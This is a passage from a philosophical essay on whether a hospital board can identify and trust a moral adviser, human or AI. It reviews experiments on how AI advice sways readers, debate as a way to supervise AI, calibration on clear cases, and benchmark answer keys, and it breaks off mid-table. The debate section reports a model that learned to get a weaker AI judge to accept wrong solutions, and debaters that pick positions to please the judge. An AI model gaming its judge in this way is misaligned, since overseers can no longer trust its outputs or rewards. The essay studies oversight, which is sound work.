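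According to Meincke and colleagues, Danica Dillion and her co-authors found a stronger preference for advice from a later model, GPT-4o. Participants rated its moral advice above both Appiah's and that of a representative sample of Americans on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness. Meincke and colleagues caution that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

Readers' opinions of an argument are also related to who they think wrote it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, had 153 people read justifications for choices in moral and non-moral scenarios, written either by other people or by two early OpenAI models. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, readers agreed with the models' answers somewhat more often than with the human ones ($d = 0.49$). Yet they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whoever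 the real author was. Believing that a machine wrote an answer may have made them less likely to agree with it, or they may have disliked the answer first and then concluded that no human would have written it.

These experiments measure how good advice seems to readers, not whether it is correct. Even a rating of "correctness" is only the rater's opinion. This applies to the expert panel too, unless the board can already recognize its members as moral experts. The experiments do establish that readers can't use their favorable impressions to distinguish a model from a respected human adviser, so they might well not notice if one were a much better judge than the other.

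### Advice that works without reasons

People in experiments don't seem to behave like a reader using Goldman's direct method, who would be moved by good reasons but not by a bare recommendation.

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. This was two weeks after its release in 2022, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked them about one of two trolley cases, diverting the trolley or pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it. They analyzed the 767 who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was.

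The advice influenced judgments in both cases, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority's verdict. It had much the same effect whether participants thought it came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor." Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without any advice. But the judgments participants said they would have made without it differed according to the advice they had read, so many must have been mistaken about its influence.

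The same team tested whether the reasons in the answers were responsible for the effect. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people the bridge case with either a full answer or just its one-sentence recommendation. The table shows the percentage who then judged it right to push the stranger.

| Advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
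|---|---|---|
| "Moral advisor," with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| "Moral advisor," no argument | 78 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77 | 23 |

The advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and adding an argument didn't increase it. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had read an argument rated the advice's plausibility at 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who hadn't rated it at 3.5. The argument apparently made people feel better about a judgment they would have made from the recommendation alone. The researchers suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, so they welcome any advice that lets them out of one and justify their choice afterward.

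These figures probably overstate how easily advice moves people. Both experiments left out participants who couldn't recall the advice, and those people probably paid less attention to it. The arguments were also only a few sentences long, and nobody's life depended on the answer. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in all. It again found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, but it didn't influence every decision, and those based on negative emotions were harder to change. A board with several days and a real patient to consider should do better than someone paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey. Still, its members would be wise to write down their own opinions before reading any advice, because they may not be able to tell afterward how much it changed their minds.

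Many current models also display reasoning steps before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this display makes a system look like an authority worth deferring to, even though the steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. They cite evidence that a supposed explanation can create trust even when its content is random. So the board should check displayed steps as it would any other argument, and give the model no credit merely for showing them.

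### Debate before a lay judge

If a lone adviser can sway people without giving reasons, it might help to have a second adviser attack what the first one says. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using debate in this way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Their idea rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A typical debate goes like this:

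1. The organizers take a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two AI models.
2. In each round, both models write a short argument for their answers. From the second round on, they can respond to what the other wrote earlier.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Researchers often repeat the debate with the arguments in reverse order, in case judges favor whichever side they read first or last. They compare the results with *consultancy*, in which the judge can question a single model that argues for one answer. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

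Early results depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In the first experiments, on questions about long passages of text, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Debate beat consultancy in later work where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, used this arrangement and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when debaters had no private information, judges who read a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question themselves.

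When an adviser has no opponent, its persuasiveness lowers the judge's accuracy instead of raising it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of supervising AI, describes experiments in which judges agreed with a lone consultant more often as it became more capable, which made their judgments less accurate. This gives the board a reason not to rely on private conversations with a very capable model.

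More recent experiments have used human judges who start with mistaken opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, with three turns each of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41 to 58 percent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51 percent before and 49 after).

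The improvement from 41 to 58 percent correct is encouraging but easy to overrate. The questions had two possible answers, so judges who forgot what they believed and guessed would be expected to reach about 50 percent, not far below the final figure. Judges who were very sure of their answers afterward were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

Carro and colleagues also had people judge in groups, as a hospital board would. When the members read the debate and then voted, with more confident votes counting for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Discussing the debate afterward did not improve accuracy further. Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance.

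Developers can also use debate to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. Over time, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong solutions, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong kept the judge accurate for much longer. With the critic, the model's accuracy peaked at about 75 percent, compared with 73 percent without it and 77 percent when the rewards came from an answer checker.

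This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long text. Lay judges in other debates are likely to have a similar bias, since the readers in Aharoni's experiment also preferred the longer passages.

### The assumption of transfer

In all of these debate experiments the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell that debate helped by counting how often judges chose correctly. Kenton and colleagues list difficult value judgments among the tasks for which such methods are most needed, but they chose mathematics because they could check the results. They leave open whether the methods extend to fields without known answers.

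Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried debate on subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their opinions on 300 questions and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across different wordings. The models then debated in front of a weaker model acting as judge. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the judge's choices with, so they could measure what persuaded it but not its accuracy.

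Models won more often when they defended the positions they had favored beforehand. This slightly supports the idea that insincere arguments are harder to make convincing. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated those that went against the debater's own opinion as better, especially in clarity and relevance. The judge also favored whichever debater replied second in each round. When the models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that would appeal to the judge described to them, even where they had earlier favored the other. In the hospital's case, a model might pick its position to suit the board.

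A more basic reason to doubt that success on factual questions will carry over to moral ones is that moral disagreements can leave a judge with nothing specific to check. In a debate about a hidden text, an honest debater can quote the sentence that proves the opponent wrong, and in mathematics, a critic can point to the line where a calculation fails. A judge much weaker than the debaters may still be able to check that sentence or line. Once the ethicist and the model disagree only about their revised premises, neither has anything like that to point to. Both may also be sincere, and as the 2025 paper observes, someone who is sincerely wrong can argue just as effectively as someone who is right.

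The board could express its uncertainty as a number if it knew how often the right side wins debates about cases like this one. If the right side won 58 percent of them, a board that started from even odds should be 58 percent confident in the winner. But nobody knows the figure for moral disputes. It could be 70 percent, or below 50 percent if the false view is easier to defend in 100 words.

Debate may still be useful for the parts of the dispute that resemble the experiments. An opponent can expose a false claim about how people with severe dementia feel, or point out that the ethicist's premise would forbid pain relief. An opponent can also raise objections that a lone adviser left out, and hearing such objections from the adviser was the board's main remaining reason to trust it.

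## Starting from moral cases that laypeople can already judge

The board tested its advisers' premises against its own verdicts. Nobody had to tell its members that the staff should relieve the pain of the patient with the broken hip and should not give blood to the Jehovah's Witness. Goldman's novice has no opinions firm enough to calibrate experts with, but hardly any adult is such a novice about morality. The main reply to the recognition problem is therefore that a layperson can calibrate an adviser on *clear cases*, which are moral cases that laypeople can judge with justified confidence and without an expert. If the adviser does well, the layperson can extend some trust to its verdicts on hard cases.

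The reply assumes that some people are better than others at moral questions, which most of us already believe about people we know. In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) argues that this would be true even if everyone could in principle work out every moral truth, because at any time some people have learned more than others. Children defer to their parents for this reason, and he doubts that the difference disappears on the day a child legally becomes an adult.

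### Checking an adviser who isn't needed

Critics could object that laypeople can check an adviser's verdict only in cases where they don't need the adviser.

Taking somebody's word on a clear moral case is odd. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* imagines Dave, who defers to Dana on whether torturing babies is wrong. Most of us would ask Dave why he needed Dana for that. McGrath made a similar point to Pierson and Gibert about non-moral questions. If two people are looking out of the same window, it is strange for one to defer to the other about the weather.

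The board doesn't want advice on the clear cases, but it can use them to test an adviser. Suppose a woman who knows a little Portuguese needs an interpreter to negotiate a lease in Lisbon. She asks a candidate to translate some sentences she already understands. If the translations are good, she has some reason to trust the candidate to interpret the lease negotiation, where she couldn't check the work herself. The board can reason the same way, by induction from the verdicts it can check to the ones it can't.

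The woman's inference can go wrong in two ways. The candidate may have learned those sentences for the interview, or may speak everyday Portuguese well but know no legal terms. Similarly, an inference from clear moral cases to hard ones works only if nobody has coached the candidate on the clear cases and judging both kinds takes the same skill.

Sometimes people need advice on questions they could normally answer themselves. McGrath mentioned Montaigne's suggestion that someone in a quarrel should ask a passing stranger to judge it, because a personal stake makes it hard to see who is being unfair. In a similar example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, a teacher asks a colleague to suggest a grade for a student who has disrupted the class all semester. The dilemma is not a problem here, because the teacher could check the colleague's fairness on the papers of students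 the teacher has no grudge against, and then rely on the colleague's suggestion for this student.

A greater difficulty is that an adviser who judges the clear cases correctly has only matched the board, as any sensible person would. The board was looking for someone with better moral judgment than its own. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, even the theories of disagreement most favorable to deference don't recommend deferring completely to an equal.

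A more promising kind of case comes from a 1999 article by Karen Jones, which Wiland (1999) reviews in *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*. Peter lives in a cooperative house that admits new members only if everybody agrees. His housemates have rejected several male applicants as sexist. Peter opposes sexism but isn't good at recognizing it. The others can sometimes get him to see it, but at other times he can't follow their reasons at all. He thinks it would be irresponsible simply to trust them, so he moves out. Jones thinks he should have accepted the judgment of the women in the house.

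Cases where Peter missed the sexism but saw it once the women explained it are better evidence than ordinary clear cases, because the women judged better than he did and he could still tell that they were right. If this happened often, he had a reason to trust them about the applicants he couldn't judge. He would need to make sure that he had really seen the sexism and hadn't just given in, since people are often wrong about how much advice has influenced them.

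Wiland doubts that Peter would have been deferring on a moral question. Perhaps he would only have learned that an applicant treats women differently from men, and could then have applied his own principles to that fact. If so, the housemates are good at noticing facts that Peter misses. The board would also benefit from such an adviser, but its present advisers agree about the facts, so it still needs to know which of them weighs those facts better.

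### Whether the same skill serves both kinds of case

Sreenivasan gives the most detailed argument for extending trust from clear cases to less clear ones. He imagines a man whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The man's apartment is tiny, so he could offer the floor, pay for a modest hotel or ask a friend with a spare couch. He can't tell whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She tells him paying would be excessive.

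To explain how anyone could know such a thing about Gina, Sreenivasan turns to kindness. Some judgments about kindness are *paradigmatic*, meaning that anyone who has the concept can make them. It is kind, for example, to help an old lady cross the street. But people who all know this still differ in how reliably they act on it, and others can see the difference. Someone who is unusually reliable about the paradigmatic cases is therefore a reasonable person to ask about the others. Sreenivasan thinks this evidence meets three requirements that skeptics consider hard to meet together in ethics:

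- it really is evidence of reliability;
- a person doesn't have to be an expert to use it;
- it isn't controversial, at least among people who share the concept of kindness.

The step from the paradigmatic cases to the others depends on his claim that both involve the same kind of moral considerations. He makes this claim about kindness but denies it about some other virtues, such as gratitude and generosity, so the argument doesn't quite cover Gina. He also thinks it is less reasonable to infer reliability about one virtue from reliability about another, and he leaves open whether there is any good way to identify experts on what is right overall.

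That last limit matters most to the board. Suppose everyone in the hospital knows that a certain nurse is exceptionally kind. The nurse could tell the board things it had not considered, such as that moving the patient to a strange ward for an intravenous drip would be terrifying. But the board has to weigh kindness to the patient now against respect for what the patient decided earlier. Sreenivasan points out that resolving such conflicts takes a different kind of judgment from recognizing what kindness requires, and that we have no particular reason to expect someone good at one to be good at the other.

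Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, have a similar doubt about moral skill in general. On their view, people's moral ability may be good in some areas and poor in others, so someone who understands how justice works in public life may not understand it within a family. The board should therefore choose clear cases as close as possible to the question it wants answered. An adviser's excellent record on fair hiring would be weak evidence of good judgment about advance refusals.

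A probability puzzle shows how well an inference from a clear case can work. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, describes the controversy that followed when the columnist Marilyn vos Savant discussed the puzzle in 1990. A game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant wrote that the contestant should switch. People with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to say she was wrong, and the controversy died down only after about 1,000 experiments in schools had confirmed her answer.

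Vos Savant also asked her readers to imagine a million doors, with the host opening all but the contestant's and one other. Almost everybody would switch in that case. Their judgment is good evidence about the original puzzle, because only the number of doors has changed and the reasoning doesn't depend on that number.

In ethics, a hard case usually differs from a clear one in a way that might matter morally. The board is sure that the staff should not give blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who refused it last week. The patient with dementia also refused treatment in advance, but is awake and enjoying life. The ethicist and the model give different answers about whether that matters, so the board can't assume that a good judge of the first case will be a good judge of the second.

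### Telling skill from mimicry

The other condition is that nobody has prepared the candidate for the clear cases. A simple calculation shows how much depends on it.

Suppose the board thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an AI model has real moral skill, so that it responds to whatever makes an answer right. Otherwise it is a mimic, which repeats the answers people usually give. The board gives it 20 clear cases and it passes them all. A skilled candidate would pass each case with a probability of 0.98. If a mimic would pass each with a probability of 0.95, the odds that the model is skilled become

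$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \left(\frac{0.98}{0.95}\right)^{20} \approx 0.25 \times 1.86 \approx 0.47$$

Odds of 0.47 to 1 are a probability of about 32 percent, so the board should still think the model is probably a mimic, even though it has a perfect score. But if a mimic would pass each case with probability only 0.70, the fraction in brackets is 1.4, its twentieth power is about 837, and the board's credence rises above 99 percent.

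The board also wants to know how far to trust the model on a hard yes-or-no question. Suppose a skilled model would answer such questions correctly 80 percent of the time and a mimic 50 percent. Before the test, the board would be 56 percent confident in the model's verdict on a hard case. The table shows the results for several kinds of mimic.

| Chance that a mimic passes each clear case | Credence in real skill after 20 passes | Confidence in the model's verdict on a hard case |
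|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 20% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 81% | 74% |
| 0.70 | over 99% | 80% |

There are good reasons to put a language model near the top of the table. It learns from an enormous amount of text in which people repeatedly say that one shouldn't steal from patients or lie to them about their treatment. Developers then train it further on answers that graders approve of, and clear cases are convenient for this training because graders agree on them most. A model with no moral skill would therefore probably pass almost any familiar clear case.

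A human con artist also knows the usual answers. But with a person, the board doesn't start at 20 percent, because most people who know that cruelty is wrong also understand something of why. The more serious worry is that the ethicist's understanding may be no better than the board's.

Adding more cases has limited value, because even a skilled model will sometimes fail, and if a mimic passes 95 percent of the time, a single failure cancels the evidence from about 30 passes. Suppose the board gives the model 300 cases and it passes 294, exactly the number expected of a skilled model. The board's credence would rise to about 90 percent. But if mimics pass 97 percent of the time, the same result justifies a credence of only 31 percent. To know which pass rate to use, the board would need to have tested a known mimic.

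The board would do better to use unfamiliar cases, which are harder to pass by copying and can still be clear. For example, a nurse opens a patient's private letters and reads every word, because the patient is blind and has asked to hear them. In another case, a doctor promises a patient to tell the family nothing, and says nothing to them, but leaves the test results open on the table where they are sitting. The first case is worded like a violation and the second like a kept promise, but almost anyone can see that the nurse did nothing wrong and the doctor did. If the board writes such cases itself and keeps them off the internet, developers can't train a model on them.

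Current models would probably pass both examples easily, and the board can't tell how much of that comes from training on thousands of similar stories. A mimic that could handle every new clear case would be as useful as a skilled adviser on those cases. The two would differ on hard cases, where the texts the mimic learned from disagree and there is no usual answer to repeat.

### Where laypeople get their moral knowledge

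Hoffmann gives two reasons for rejecting the suggestion that laypeople can use their own moral knowledge to identify experts. The first is that the knowledge they would need is too specialized. People look for a moral expert when a question is difficult, and the ordinary conviction that cruelty is wrong doesn't help them judge how well an adviser has handled such a question.

This objection to calibrating on the easiest cases is fair, but it assumes that everyone has the same small amount of moral knowledge. A nurse with 20 years of experience with dementia patients may find some cases clear that a lawyer on the same board can't judge, while the lawyer may easily see that a relative has pressured someone into signing a document. Jones and Schroeter argue that moral experts are easier to identify if moral expertise has many strands and is usually limited to a particular domain. Laypeople can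 then choose whom to trust on which questions without being experts on all of them.

To choose well, people have to know where their own judgment is poor. In *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, Jones and Schroeter recommend mapping one's own strengths and weaknesses in moral matters. Their example of someone without such a map is a dean on a committee to appoint a philosopher. The philosophers tell him that one candidate's work is the best, but he can't see it. His attitude, as Jones and Schroeter put it, is "convince me, or you must be wrong." He falls back on the standards of his own field and threatens to block the appointment, believing that his conscience requires it.

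The dean is calibrating the philosophers against another field's standards. A hospital board could easily make the same mistake. Jones and Schroeter expect people in dominant positions to trust themselves too much and people in subordinate positions to trust themselves too little. So a senior surgeon may be certain that a case is clear, while a nurse who knows it isn't says nothing. Before testing anyone, board members could each write down separately which cases they consider clear and how sure they are.

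Hoffmann's second reason is that laypeople got their moral knowledge from earlier supposed experts, such as parents, teachers and clergy. If so, anyone who uses this knowledge to find an expert is assuming that those people were experts, which nobody has shown.

The assumption is weaker than Hoffmann makes it sound. A child can learn that hitting people is wrong from parents with ordinary moral judgment, just as a child can learn to count from parents who are bad at mathematics. The parents have to be right about hitting, but they don't have to be markedly more reliable than most people, as a moral expert would be. In a review of McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, Phillips (2020) agrees with her that moral knowledge has an important social dimension and that individuals can properly draw on what others know.

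But parents and teachers can also pass on terrible mistakes. Phillips reports that McGrath compares the claim that slavery is unjust with the claim that one plus one is two. Both now seem obviously true to many people. Yet countless people in the past fully understood the first claim and would have thought it obviously false, while probably few people who understood the second have ever thought so. A hospital board in 1750 might have sincerely considered it a clear case that an owner may recapture a runaway slave, and failed the one candidate who disagreed.

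Phillips thinks there are better examples of self-evident moral claims. He follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who distinguished the considerations for or against an action from what we ought to do all things considered. One example is that if an action would cause pain, that is a reason not to do it. It would be hard to show that, until recently, large numbers of people found this claim obviously false.

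These claims are safer to rely on, but they make a poor test. Asked whether pain is a reason against an action, the ethicist and the model both answer yes, and so would practically any mimic. In general, the more certain the board wants to be of the answers, the more it has to choose questions that every candidate will get right.

### When the circle is vicious

Hoffmann's second ground is in effect a charge of circularity, and one can make the same charge against calibration itself, because the board starts by trusting its own moral judgment in order to find out whose moral judgment to trust.

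Calibration doesn't have to be viciously circular, because it doesn't have to assume what it is meant to prove. The board assumes, for instance, that the staff may not force treatment on a lucid adult to simplify the paperwork, and it concludes that the ethicist's advice on hard cases is worth more than a stranger's. A person could accept the assumption and deny the conclusion. The board assumes that it has some moral knowledge, but not that it or the ethicist has moral expertise.

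A milder circle remains, because the board uses moral judgment to check moral judgment. William Alston discussed this kind of circle in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Suppose you try to show that your eyesight is reliable by listing the many times you seemed to see something and it was really there. Your premises don't include the claim that eyesight is reliable, but you relied on perception to learn that the things were there, so in practice you took its reliability for granted. Alston argued that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable.

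We test eyesight by using eyesight, and nobody concludes that we can't tell who sees well. An optician uses her own eyes to check a patient's, and a patient can check his own by covering one and then the other. These tests can still come out badly. Paulina Sliwa has objected on related grounds to the demand for an independent check in ethics. She argues that if a person can't be shown to be reliable without one, then none of us could assess our own moral judgment either.

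An awkward consequence of Alston's condition is that someone can use a crystal ball to confirm that the ball is usually right, and from the inside the procedure looks the same as it does with a reliable source. McGrath makes a similar complaint about reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and considered judgments until they fit together. As Phillips explains, she imagines someone whose considered judgments include a moral requirement to kill at random now and then. This person could apply the method perfectly and still not be justified in the result. They could also calibrate advisers perfectly against their own judgments, and would choose a dangerous adviser as a result.

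Phillips replies that people who start from sincere, considered judgments that are wrong have had bad luck, which doesn't make them unjustified. That may be a good reason not to blame them, but it doesn't help anyone their adviser harms. The comparison with eyesight is also imperfect, because people may never notice that their moral judgment is faulty, whereas those with faulty vision soon bump into things.

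The board can notice some of its mistakes, though, if it also uses the adviser's answers to check its own judgments. In another of McGrath's examples, as Phillips describes it, someone believes that a certain behavior is seriously wrong, then discovers that a person they know to be morally upstanding regularly engages in it. Depending on the details, they might reasonably become less sure that the behavior is wrong. Similarly, when a good adviser fails a clear case, the board may be wrong. If the board judges 95 percent of its clear cases correctly, the adviser judges 98 percent of them correctly, and their errors are independent, the adviser is right in 72 percent of their disagreements.

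But the board can't observe the 98 percent. It can see only how often the adviser agrees with it, so a correction looks the same as a mistake. When they disagree, the board can ask for an explanation and look at the case again, as Peter did. If it never does this, it will end up with an adviser who shares its errors. But it also isn't testing the adviser if it gives way every time.

Calibration becomes circular if the test includes the disputed question. Suppose a board member who favors treatment proposes, as a clear case, that a hospital must never let a contented patient die of something curable. The model passes and the ethicist fails. The board then treats the patient on the model's advice, citing its superior judgment, when the test only showed that the model shared an opinion already held on the board. To prevent this, the board can drop any case that one of its advisers would reject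 for the same reasons that divide them over the patient. But this rule is most likely to remove the cases most similar to the patient's, which are also the most informative.

### Whether using the check takes expertise

Some of McGrath's claim that ethics has no independent check survives calibration on clear cases, and Cosker-Rowland's defense of her argument helps to show how much. McGrath's skepticism concerns only controversial moral beliefs, such as those about abortion or the death penalty. She exempts cases where you have more reason to suspect your opponents of a mistake than yourself, because either a widespread consensus or the experts are on your side.

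The first exemption covers the clear cases. The board may keep believing that torture is wrong even if it meets somebody who disagrees, because nearly everyone else agrees with the board. According to McGrath, the second exemption doesn't help the board with hard cases, since we can't identify the experts. Cosker-Rowland explains that we can check weather forecasters against past weather that nobody disputes, but we have no agreed set of moral facts for checking philosophers or priests on controversial issues.

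Jason Decker and Daniel Groll objected that McGrath's standard would also undermine science. Some pastors believe that the earth is at most 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils to make it look older. Because they dispute the fossil record as a check, by McGrath's standard we apparently couldn't know that biologists are the experts on the age of the earth. Cosker-Rowland replies that, other things being equal, we should prefer a theory that doesn't add new kinds of things to the world, and a God who plants fossils is such an addition. He argues that this principle doesn't need an independent check, because the vast majority of people who have thought about it accept it, apparently including the pastors.

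By the same reasoning, the board doesn't need an independent check on its clear cases, as long as nearly everyone accepts them. This defense of McGrath therefore still allows calibration to start from those cases. Once both sides accept the preference for simpler theories, it counts against the pastors, but the clear cases don't count against either the ethicist or the model, who both accept them. To favor one of them, the board would need to assume that the one who did slightly better on the clear cases is also the better judge of the hard one, and there is no consensus about that.

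Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, raises a more general objection to the search for ways to recognize experts. He agrees that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people use them, but he thinks novices can't use them to work out from scratch whom to trust, because applying them properly takes expertise. For instance, a novice who wants to know whether scientists' agreement is independent has to judge how much the scientists ought to rely on each other. All scientists rely on others to some extent, but the appropriate amount probably differs between computational linguists and glaciologists, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely on each other too much.

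Levy compares novices who attempt this with experts who make confident pronouncements outside their own fields, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing. He thinks people can instead use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. This works if they trust the right sources to begin with, but it almost never helps people who are completely at a loss or already on the wrong side of an issue.

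Calibration on clear cases fits this description well, since it extends the board's trust in some of its own verdicts to an adviser. The board isn't completely at a loss, so Levy's argument still allows it to use those verdicts. But his point about expertise applies to the claim that the same skill works for both clear and hard cases. To judge whether the transfusion case is relevantly similar to the dementia case, the board would need to know whether a patient's present contentment changes what the hospital owes them, which is the question it hoped an expert would answer.

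How much expertise this takes depends on how far the board wants to extend its trust. If the ethicist has judged well in many cases of unconscious patients who left written refusals, the board could reasonably follow the ethicist's advice about a similar patient whose refusal is slightly ambiguous. It needs only to see that the new case raises no new kind of consideration. It has much less reason to follow the ethicist about a patient who is awake and content. Calibration is therefore useful for many moderately difficult questions, but probably not for the one before the board.

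### Certifiers who disagree about which cases are clear

The board is choosing an adviser for itself, but a certifier declares an adviser fit for many hospitals to rely on. Suppose two certifiers each write a test for advisers on the care of dying patients. One works for a group of religious hospitals and considers it clear that staff must never withdraw a feeding tube from a patient who is not close to death. The other considers it just as clear that staff must withdraw the tube if the patient refused it in advance.

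*Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* describes a department whose ethicists make the same recommendations in the vast majority of their consultations, despite their different approaches. One is a Kantian, another a pragmatist, and a third a particularist, who doubts that general principles settle moral questions. A fourth won't commit to any one approach. Colleagues in one department may influence each other, but two certifiers with different approaches could probably still find plenty of cases on which they agree.

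Suppose the two certifiers agree on 25 of 40 cases and give opposite answers to the other 15. The ethicist and the model both give the agreed answers to the 25. On the other 15, the ethicist always agrees with the first certifier and the model with the second. If the certifiers use all 40 cases, the first will score the ethicist at 40 and the model at 25, and the second will give the reverse scores, so each will believe a different candidate is the better judge. If they use only the 25, the two candidates will tie, and a mimic would probably tie with them.

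Sreenivasan's third requirement, that the evidence should not be controversial, is easy to meet among people who share a moral outlook but much harder to meet across a whole country. If the first certifier were right about all 15 disputed cases, its test would be the better one, but it could not show this to hospitals that share the other certifier's view. The political philosopher David Estlund argues that even people who do know better don't thereby gain the authority to decide for others who could reasonably reject their claim to expertise.

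## Scoring an AI model against answers written by people

The two certifiers in that example disagree about feeding tubes, but both write down the answers they consider right before testing anyone, then count how many of them a candidate gives. Researchers mostly test the moral judgment of AI models the same way. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models on moral questions. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the verdicts of paid online workers or experts. An *answer key* is any set of verdicts or scoring rubrics that people write in advance for this purpose.

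Suppose the hospital hires a company to test its AI model. The company works in five steps, and each requires a moral judgment from somebody:

1. It chooses 100 cases. Someone has to decide which moral questions an adviser most needs to get right, and which are too divisive to ask. If no case involves dementia, the board will learn nothing about how the model handles patients like the one with pneumonia.
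2. It pays people to write the key. They write either a verdict on each case or a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should make. They have to judge what is right, or at least what matters and how much.
3. It puts the cases to the model and collects the answers. Whoever words a case decides which facts are worth mentioning, and whoever designs the answer sheet decides which replies to allow. A sheet that offers only "right" and "wrong" leaves no room for "talk to the daughter first," which may be the best advice.
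4. It scores the answers. If every case is worth one point, fibbing about a parking fee is as bad a mistake as forcing treatment on a lucid adult. If the cases have different weights, someone has to choose the weights.
5. It sets a pass mark. With a mark of 90 percent, the hospital will accept up to ten mistakes in 100 cases, so someone has to decide how much harm those mistakes may do.

### A key made of common opinion

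*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early test of this kind with more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. ETHICS is still in use, and is one of the benchmarks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote slightly fewer than half of the everyday cases. Other workers relabeled them, and Hendrycks and colleagues threw out those with low agreement. The other cases are longer and come from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the storyteller was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement. They avoided subjects like mercy killing and capital punishment. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter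 might have a good reason to do it.

The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020, now long obsolete, averaged 71 percent on the ordinary questions and 48 percent on a harder set. When annotators in India answered the everyday cases, they matched the key 93.9 percent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that cultures disagree somewhat about the right answers. Some of the mismatches may have been carelessness. Still, on about one case in 16, either the key or the Indian annotators were wrong, and we can't tell from the data which.

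RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019, reached 90.4 percent on the same questions after training on thousands of similar examples from the same source. Few people would conclude from this that its moral judgment was nearly as good as that of the people in India. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task as predicting widespread moral judgments. Majority opinion is a suitable answer key for that task, but it is less suitable for a hospital that wants to know whether a model's judgments are correct.

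### What a mistaken key does to the scores

Suppose the testing company's answer key is right on 80 of its 100 yes-or-no cases. A perfect moral judge would agree with the key on those 80 and disagree on the other 20, scoring 80. A model that had learned to reproduce the key would score 100, despite being wrong on 20 cases. The model would rank above the perfect judge, who would fail if the pass mark were 85.

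This is the problem the board had when it marked past verdicts by its own opinions, but mistakes in a key don't always spoil the ranking. Suppose a candidate gives correct verdicts with probability $a$, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the key's. It agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

$$0.8a + 0.2(1 - a) = 0.2 + 0.6a$$

A candidate who is right 95 percent of the time can expect to score 77, and one who is right 70 percent of the time can expect 62. The scores are too low and too close together, but the better judge still scores higher. The ranking goes wrong when a candidate shares the key's mistakes. The fourth candidate in the table is right on 76 of the 80 cases the key gets right, but repeats 18 of the key's 20 mistakes.

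| Candidate | Correct verdicts out of 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100 | 80 |
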